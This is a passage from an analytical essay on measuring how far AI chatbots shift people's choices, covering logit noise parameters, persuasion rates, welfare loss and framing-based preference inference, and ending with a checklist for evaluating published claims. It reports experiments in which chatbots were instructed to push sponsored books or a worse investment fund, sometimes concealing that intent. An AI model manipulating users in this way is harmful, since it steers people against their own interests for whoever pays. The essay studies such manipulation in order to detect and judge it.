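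A lower λ can still improve the overall guarantee, because a less consistent user also reacts less to small mistakes in her estimates. If her estimates are wrong by at most η, part of the estimation error is exp(4λη) − 1. With two actions and η = 0.01, lowering λ from 10 to 5 reduces the sum of this part and the limit on noise from 0.56 to 0.36. With η = 0.001, the same change raises the sum from 0.11 to 0.16. Errors as small as 0.001 may be out of reach in practice. By the formula in the proof, even getting η down to 0.01 with 95% probability could take about 10²⁰ rounds of conversation, although fewer might be enough.

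The proof fails if λ depends on which AI the user is talking to. In equilibrium, no company would gain by making its AI behave like a perfectly aligned one, which gives one inequality for each company. Collina and colleagues multiply each inequality by the company's weight and add them up, then use the market condition to replace the companies' utilities with the user's. This works only if the user would make nearly the same choices whichever company changed its AI. They show this by proving that two sets of similar estimates lead to similar choice probabilities, but that proof uses the same λ for both sets.

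If talking to the AIs halves λ no matter which company switches, this step still works and only the numbers change. But if λ is 10 when one company switches and 5 when another does, then even with perfect estimates, the user would choose the better of two actions 0.2 apart 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. The proof measures the difference in her behaviour by adding up the differences in probability over both actions, which gives 0.30 instead of 0. The guarantee weakens by at least that amount.

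Collina and colleagues also prove a version without quantal response, in which the user tries out the AIs and then uses only the best one. She does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. But this version assumes that she always takes the action she believes is best, so an AI that confuses her would undermine this guarantee too.

### Persuasion schemes that depend on β

A persuader can also be wrong about β. Feng and colleagues model a sender who commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the receiver in each state of the world. Suppose plan B suits 40% of customers, who would gain 1 unit by choosing it, while the other 60% would lose 1 unit. The seller knows which customers it suits, but the customers don't. The seller recommends B to everyone it suits and to some of the others, and tells the rest that it doesn't suit them.

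Perfectly consistent customers follow the recommendation as long as they don't expect to lose by it on average. The seller can therefore recommend B to as many unsuited customers as suited ones, and sell it to 80% of all customers. With β = 3, the same rule sells B to only 41% of all customers, because only half of those who get the recommendation buy when the average gain is zero. Recommending B to only about 17 of every 60 unsuited customers raises sales to 46%.

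By treating people as perfectly consistent, this seller thus loses about a tenth of the sales it could make. Feng and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds half if the sender cares only about what the receiver does and uses a rule that groups the most favourable states under one message and reveals the others exactly. But if the sender's payoff also depends on the state, as when a video platform earns more from some videos than from others, no rule guarantees any fixed fraction of the best possible result for every β.

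Both theorems assume that β is the same for every message, so they don't apply if the messages change it. The best strategy for a sender who cares only about people's choices is to tell less consistent people more, but this could backfire if the extra information made them even less consistent.

### Learning rewards from influenced choices

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use the logit formula, usually with a fixed β, to fit a reward model that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 unit more to people than a wrong but confident one, and β = 1. Without any influence, 73% would choose the accurate answer. If the confident tone leads 75% to choose the wrong one, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a different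 fixed β, the wrong answer would still score higher, though by a different amount.

In May 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposed giving each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If the judge sees little sign of bias, β is close to 1. If it sees strong signs, β is close to 0 and the comparison has little effect on training. The judge considers which answer the person chose as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common mistake keeps full weight.

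The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring. They created the preference labels themselves rather than using human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two sets of questions, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these labels and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. With a separate β for each comparison, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time. On the smaller set, using separate β values also did much better than a fixed β (49% correct against 9–10%), but the gain over the untrained model was not significant with only 21 test questions.

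A short calculation shows why no fixed β worked. When two answers have equal scores, each comparison raises the chosen answer's score in proportion to that comparison's β. With three biased choices for every correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead only if the β for correct choices is more than three times the β for biased ones, which is impossible when all comparisons share the same β.

Success therefore depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the types of bias that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, but at most 1 point higher for those it recognised less than 55% of the time. Recognising persuasion may be harder than recognising a textbook bias, and a judge that agreed with the persuader would give less weight to the people who resisted.

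The new β also depends on the choice it is meant to explain, so it is not a noise parameter in the usual sense. Suppose the correct answer is worth 1 unit more, and β is 0.9 for people who choose it and 0.1 for people who don't. The logit formula then gives a 71% probability of choosing the correct answer and a 48% probability of choosing the wrong one, which add up to 119% instead of 100%. In this method, β sets how much each choice is trusted, so it cannot measure how much noisier people become under persuasion.

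The researchers acknowledge that letting an AI discount what people say they prefer may be paternalistic, but reply that they allow this only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. Their test questions also have correct answers, whereas a choice between health plans often has no correct answer.

How much damage a wrong model of people does depends on where the errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study algorithms that infer rewards from how people perform a task. In the worst case, even a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. They also prove a more reassuring result for cases in which the logarithm of each action's probability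 is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the actual behaviour, and c measures how strongly the function curves. Under this condition, a more accurate model of people gives a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The algorithm had to infer the landing pad's location from how people flew, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers brought the assumed behaviour closer to people's actual behaviour, and small errors in the model of behaviour never led to large errors in the location.

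Hong and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because it requires an adversary to place the errors. A persuader may have reason to do something similar by influencing exactly the choices an algorithm will learn from. The worst-case theorem doesn't cover this directly, since it concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions instead of a choice between two answers. But results for natural mistakes, such as misjudging gravity, may not carry over to mistakes someone else induced.

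### The case for a fixed β

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the logit model but also describe its attractions. A single parameter covers everything from random to perfect choice, and several theories lead to the same formula. In one, it is the least specific distribution that matches certain facts about observed behaviour, and in another it follows from the effort people must spend to find out which option is best.

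The model can also predict well when nobody is trying to persuade anyone, as it did for the lotteries in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

Assuming a constant β also makes estimates more precise. In the earlier example with four groups of 400 choices, letting β differ between the control and persuasion groups gave a shift of 1.23 log-odds with a standard error of 0.26. Using the same β for both groups halves the standard error to 0.13 but raises the estimated shift to 1.63. If β is constant, the second estimate is better. If β fell to 0.74, as estimated in the first fit, the 95% interval around the second estimate (1.38 to 1.89) excludes the true shift. A fixed β is most useful when a study has too few choices to estimate a change in noise and there is independent evidence that any change is small.

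Finally, a user can adopt a fixed β on purpose. Collina and colleagues suggest that their quantal response rule could be such a commitment instead of a description of human error. If she always takes the best option, a tiny change in her estimates may switch her choice completely, whereas under the logit rule a small change in her estimates changes her behaviour only slightly. She may find it hard to keep to the logit rule while an AI is trying to persuade her, but an organisation could enforce it with software that takes her final estimates and draws an option with a fixed λ. The AIs could then still influence her estimates, but not λ.

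## Reporting the size of the shift and judging it

A chatbot that raises an option's share from 1% to 5% shifts choices by almost the same amount in log-odds as one that raises it from 22% to 61%, but the second changes about ten times as many choices. Neither measure shows whether anyone is worse off. Researchers therefore need one number for how far choices moved and another for how much worse off the shift left people, and both numbers are incomplete.

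### Percentage points, log-odds and the persuasion rate

The shift in percentage points measures how many more people chose the promoted option, which is what an insurer or a regulator wants to know. But it depends on how many people were close to indifferent, so it may not be the same in another group. A change in log-odds applies better to other groups if promotion shifts the log-odds by roughly the same amount in each, but it can make an effect on a few people look large.

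Economists often use a third measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, survey research on messages to consumers, voters, donors and investors, and compare the effects by the persuasion rate. This is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not otherwise have done what it asks:

f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would take the action without any message. Suppose mailed reminders to vote raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

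The next table applies all three measures to the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares, with the search page's 22.4% as the starting point.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 4.4 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 38.8 | 1.7 | 50% |
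| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 33.1 | 1.5 | 43% |
| The same, with intent concealed | 40.7% | 18.3 | 0.9 | 24% |

The published standard errors give 95% intervals of about 1.4 to 2.0 log-odds for the open sales pitch and 0.6 to 1.2 for the concealed one. If the open pitch added the same δ to every sponsored book, 1.7 is an estimate of that δ. That estimate would be too low if some readers were much more likely than others to choose a sponsored book anyway, because pooling readers who differ this way shrinks the change in log-odds. The open pitch's effect is 1.5 when measured against the placement chatbot instead of the search page. None of these figures measures distance from a stated preference, because nobody rated the books beforehand.

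A persuasion rate of 50% is far above most rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, such as 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing before a 1998 election in New Haven and 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content. But the voters had to go to a polling station, whereas the readers were going to pick a book anyway and only had to switch to a different one.

Choosing a measure means choosing a model of how people respond to persuasion. When everyone in the treatment group receives the message, the persuasion rate formula rearranges to y_T = f + (1 − f)y_0, the earlier formula for people who simply follow advice. The persuasion rate is therefore constant across products if a fixed share of people follow the advice, whereas the change in log-odds is constant if promotion adds a fixed amount of utility.

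In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, promoting fund A shifted choices by 2.0 log-odds both among investors for whom A was better and among those for whom it was worse. The persuasion rates, again calculated from the published shares, were 64% and 45%, so a single log-odds figure summarises the effect of promoting A better than a single persuasion rate does. When the chatbot promoted fund B, both measures differed between the groups, with shifts of 0.7 and 1.0 log-odds and persuasion rates of 44% and 59%.

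Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that someone takes the action with the message, given that they would not have taken it without the message. The usual formula can give a different value, and its approximate version can exceed 100%. Suppose a mailer reaches 10% of people and raises overall turnout by 3 points, when 80% would have voted anyway. The approximate formula gives 150%, because it assumes that only 20% of those who got the mailer would not have voted without it, when the true share must be at least 30%. This problem does not arise in an experiment where everyone in the treatment group talks to the chatbot.

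The definition matches the formula only if the message never turns anyone away from a sponsored book. Some readers may have avoided one because the chatbot pressed it on them. If so, the 50% figure is too low, and the true rate could be as high as 79% given the published shares.

A persuasion rate measured by following individuals can also include random changes in their choices. If readers are alike and their random errors are independent on each visit, 61% of those who passed over the sponsored books on the search page would choose one with the chatbot, the same share as among all readers. But 22% would also choose one on a second visit to the search page, and so would count as persuaded. This measure therefore needs a repeat measurement without persuasion.

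### What the shift cost

To measure what people lost by their own lights, the researcher can use the ratings they gave before the conversation:

loss = average of (rating of favourite − rating of chosen option) with the persuader, minus the same average without one.

Suppose two chatbots each move 20 out of 100 participants from plan A to plan B. One moves people who rated A one point higher than B, and the other moves people who rated it five points higher. Both effects are 20 percentage points, but the average loss is 0.2 rating points per participant in the first case and 1.0 in the second. If participants only ranked the plans, the researcher can count how many ended up with a lower-ranked plan, but not how much worse they considered it. The loss is also calculated from the first ratings, so it includes people who had good reason to change their minds, such as someone who switched after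 learning that her doctor does not accept her favourite plan.

Researchers can express either the strength of the push or the size of the loss in money. To express the strength, they find the discount that would have moved choices equally far. If every $10 off plan B's monthly premium adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it, a shift of 1.5 is equivalent to a $30 discount. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study of supermarket purchases in which one more television commercial a week had the same effect on an average inexperienced household as a 10-cent price cut. The equivalent discount depends on how sensitive people are to price. If they barely notice the premium, a weak sales pitch will seem to be worth a large discount.

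People can lose very little money even when they are strongly pushed toward a worse choice. In the fund experiment, the final values of the two funds differed by |0.06x − 4| units times the growth of the index, where x is the amount invested per period. With the published odds of the index rising or falling, the growth factor averages 11.1 over the six periods. Since 400 units were worth £1, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 5.6 pence on average. Someone who invested the minimum of 15 lost about 8.6 pence on average, the largest expected loss possible. By comparison, a human adviser earned £2.50 for securing the wrong choice.

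The participants lost only pennies, so the experiment did them little harm. The same steering could do more harm in the decisions that Greubel and colleagues designed the task to resemble, where costs compound. An extra annual fee of 0.5% takes about 14% of a lump sum over 30 years.

The stakes in Salvi and colleagues' study were also low. In a pilot, participants offered $2 instead of their book almost always took the money. Stronger preferences might have been harder to shift.

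### How many choices depended on the promotion

Reversed promotion makes it possible to estimate how many people would have chosen differently if the persuader had promoted the other option. With the neutrally presented chatbot, 87.2% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it and 34.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. If promotion never pushed anyone the wrong way, the investors divide into three groups (a calculation from the published shares):

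- 34.4% would have chosen the better fund whichever one the chatbot promoted.
- 12.8% would have chosen the worse fund whichever one it promoted.
- 52.8% would have chosen whichever fund it promoted.

With about 300 investors in each arm, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 46% to 59%. If some investors reacted against the chatbot and chose the opposite fund, the share whose choice depended on the promotion was larger, possibly as high as 78%.

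The 52.8% includes both people the chatbot could have helped and people it could have misled. Since 63.7% chose the better fund without advice, about 29 of the 53 points come from investors who would have chosen that fund on their own, and about 24 from investors who would not. This split assumes that promotion did not push anyone the wrong way compared with no advice.

### The earlier statement or the later choice?

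A person says she prefers plan A, then signs up for plan B after talking to a chatbot meant to steer her to B. The argument for trusting her stated preference over her choice is that nobody with an interest in the answer had influenced that preference. If the same chatbot would have steered her to A had the other insurer paid for it, her choice is better evidence of who paid than of what she wants. About half the investors in the fund experiment seem to have been in this position.

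The participant's earlier statement may also be unreliable, because she may have formed the preference on the spot and had nothing at stake when she stated it. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as having several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. An interview may bring out her values while her choice reflects a want, or the reverse. The two would then differ without any persuasion, and it isn't obvious that her interview answer should take priority.

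The argument for the later choice is strongest when the chatbot told her something true and relevant. Suppose she rated plan A at 8 and plan B at 6, and 4 of A's points came from being able to keep her doctor. If the chatbot correctly tells her that her doctor does not accept plan A, A is worth only 4 to her. Choosing B is then a 2-point loss by her original ratings, but a 2-point gain when the same values are applied to the correct facts.

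Each fund had one fee that was lower than the other's, so an adviser could mislead investors into choosing the worse fund without saying anything false. The chatbots mentioned the fees in 90.8% of conversations and the human advisers in 80.5%. Investors who moved to the worse fund may have learned a fact about one fee without learning how the two fees combined.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that choices can reveal well-being at all when it depends on how a person came to choose. His example is someone who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty, but would have been happier if someone else had imposed an unequal split. Offering to let someone else decide would not reliably show this, because he might feel guilty about accepting. The experiments on charitable giving have the same problem. A donor who gives more after talking to an AI may value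 the charity more, or may be giving to relieve guilt that the AI caused.

Bernheim still thinks policy should be based on people's choices. Choices may be good proxies for well-being, deferring to them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect in themselves. That leaves open what to do when choices conflict.

### Preferences inferred from choices that depend on framing

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose respecting a person's choices only where they agree with one another. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that an outside planner would not count as part of the options, such as which one is the default. They rank x above y only if the person unambiguously chooses x over y, meaning that she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

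If an analyst treats which option the chatbot promotes as an ancillary condition, someone who picks A when the chatbot promotes A and B when it promotes B has not unambiguously chosen either, so the criterion can't rank A and B. The criterion also can't rank any options for people whose choices follow the logit formula, because noise gives every option some chance of being chosen. An analyst could relax the criterion by asking which option each person chooses more than half the time under every kind of promotion, but this requires repeated choices from each person.

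Bernheim and Rangel also allow analysts to discard some choices first, such as those made in situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". Analysts can't identify those situations from choices alone. An analyst who discards every choice made after a sales pitch has already decided to trust the earlier statement. New information is different, because in their framework the set of options depends on what the person knows about them. Once the woman learns about her doctor, she faces a new choice that doesn't conflict with her earlier one.

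Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make stronger assumptions and can therefore work with one choice per person. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% whose choice does not depend on the policy, the share who prefer to agree is 40/75, or 53%. In general, if Y(1) is the option's share when the frame favours it and Y(0) its share when the frame favours the other option, this figure is

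Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

The method rests on four assumptions, and a persuasive chatbot can violate most of them.

| Assumption | Meaning for a chatbot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | What a person really prefers does not depend on which option the chatbot promotes | The chatbot gives relevant information or changes tastes |
| Exogeneity | Who hears which promotion is unrelated to how they would choose | The company decides whom to target |
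| Consistency | Someone who would choose the same option under either promotion prefers it | The person makes the same mistake both times |
| Monotonicity | Promotion never pushes anyone away from the promoted option | Some people react against a sales pitch |

The fund experiment allows a rare check of the third assumption. Goldin and Reck's formula implies that 73% of the investors who would have ignored the promotion prefer the better fund and 27% prefer the worse one. But the worse fund pays less in every case, so nobody who wants more money has a reason to prefer it. Those 27%, about one in eight of all investors, were probably making the same mistake under both promotions.

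The remaining people's preferences are harder to infer. In the privacy example, between 40% and 65% of the population prefers to agree, depending on how many of the 25% who follow the default would rather agree. Without monotonicity, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing it by comparing people with similar characteristics, or by using something, such as time pressure, that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing what they want.

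An AI that tailors its pitch to each person undermines much of this. A default is the same for everyone, but a chatbot promoting B may have a different conversation with each person. Randomly assigning the promoted option still gives a valid average effect for that particular chatbot. But the consistent choosers, who would choose the same option whichever one was promoted, are now only the people for whom this chatbot found no effective pitch. A better chatbot would move some of them, and one that could move everybody would leave no consistent choosers to learn from. The share of the population that prefers B could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

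Tailoring also makes it risky to assume that people who yielded want the same things as similar people who did not. If the chatbot pitches well to frequent travellers and poorly to everyone else, the travellers will be missing from the group that resisted. Time pressure may not help either, because the chatbot can change its pitch when it detects that a customer is in a hurry. A tailored pitch is also more likely to tell a customer something relevant, because it uses facts about her. If it does, separability fails and her new choice may be the right one.

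### Tests that help to decide

A shift is easiest to judge when one option is objectively dominated, meaning it is worse for everybody in every case. Moving people to that option harms them, whatever they said beforehand and however content they are. Greubel and colleagues propose a rule that a financial firm's AI should not recommend a dominated product unless the firm documents something about the client that reverses the ranking. Few decisions outside finance have an option that is worse in every respect, so the test will rarely apply there.

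Checking the chatbot's claims works in more cases. The researcher can mark each claim as true or false, then judge whether it matters given the person's stated priorities and whether the chatbot left out something that would have offset it. To test whether an omission mattered, the researcher can give the missing facts to a randomly selected group before they choose. If they return to their original preference, the omission probably caused the shift.

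Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the shift in choices. On a scale from 1 to 5, investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is significant, but most people who receive bad advice evidently don't notice.

Telling people about the promotion and letting them choose again comes closer to measuring whether they endorse the result. The second choice should include all the original options, whereas Salvi and colleagues' experiment offered only the book or a dollar. Learning that the chatbot was promoting an option can also annoy people enough that they reject a choice that suited them. A comparison group whose chatbot promoted the option they already preferred would show how much of the change comes from annoyance.

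Persistence helps distinguish a changed preference from a passing one, but people also stay with bad choices. Kanwal and Tran cite sunk-cost research showing that people who have invested in a failing course of action tend to continue even when stopping would be better. Someone still on plan B a year later may just have wanted to avoid the paperwork of switching. The researcher can estimate this inertia by assigning plan B to some people at random, without a sales pitch, and seeing how many stay.

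These tests can give conflicting results. Kanwal and Tran argue that acceptable AI influence should leave people with values that they endorse on reflection and that rest on good evidence, and that it should have limits to guard against manipulation. If someone confirms a choice after disclosure but the choice depends on a false claim, it meets the endorsement condition but not the evidence condition. Researchers should then report both results instead of combining them into a single verdict.

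### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the comparison group have no advice, a neutral conversation or the opposite promotion?
2. Did the researchers record each person's preferences before the AI spoke?
3. How often did people depart from their stated preferences when nobody tried to persuade them?
4. Do the authors give both shares as well as the difference? Without the starting share, a reader can't convert percentage points into log-odds or a persuasion rate.
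5. Did chance decide which option the AI promoted, and was the shift similar in both directions?
6. If the authors report a shift in utility, did they assume that β stayed the same or test it with choices at several utility gaps?
7. What did participants stand to lose? People may give way more easily over a few pence than over a pension.
8. Were the AI's claims true, and what did it leave out?
9. Could people choose again from all the options, both after learning about the promotion and after some time had passed?
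10. How many AI models, sets of instructions and kinds of decision does the evidence cover? A result for one chatbot selling one product is weak evidence about persuasive AI in general.
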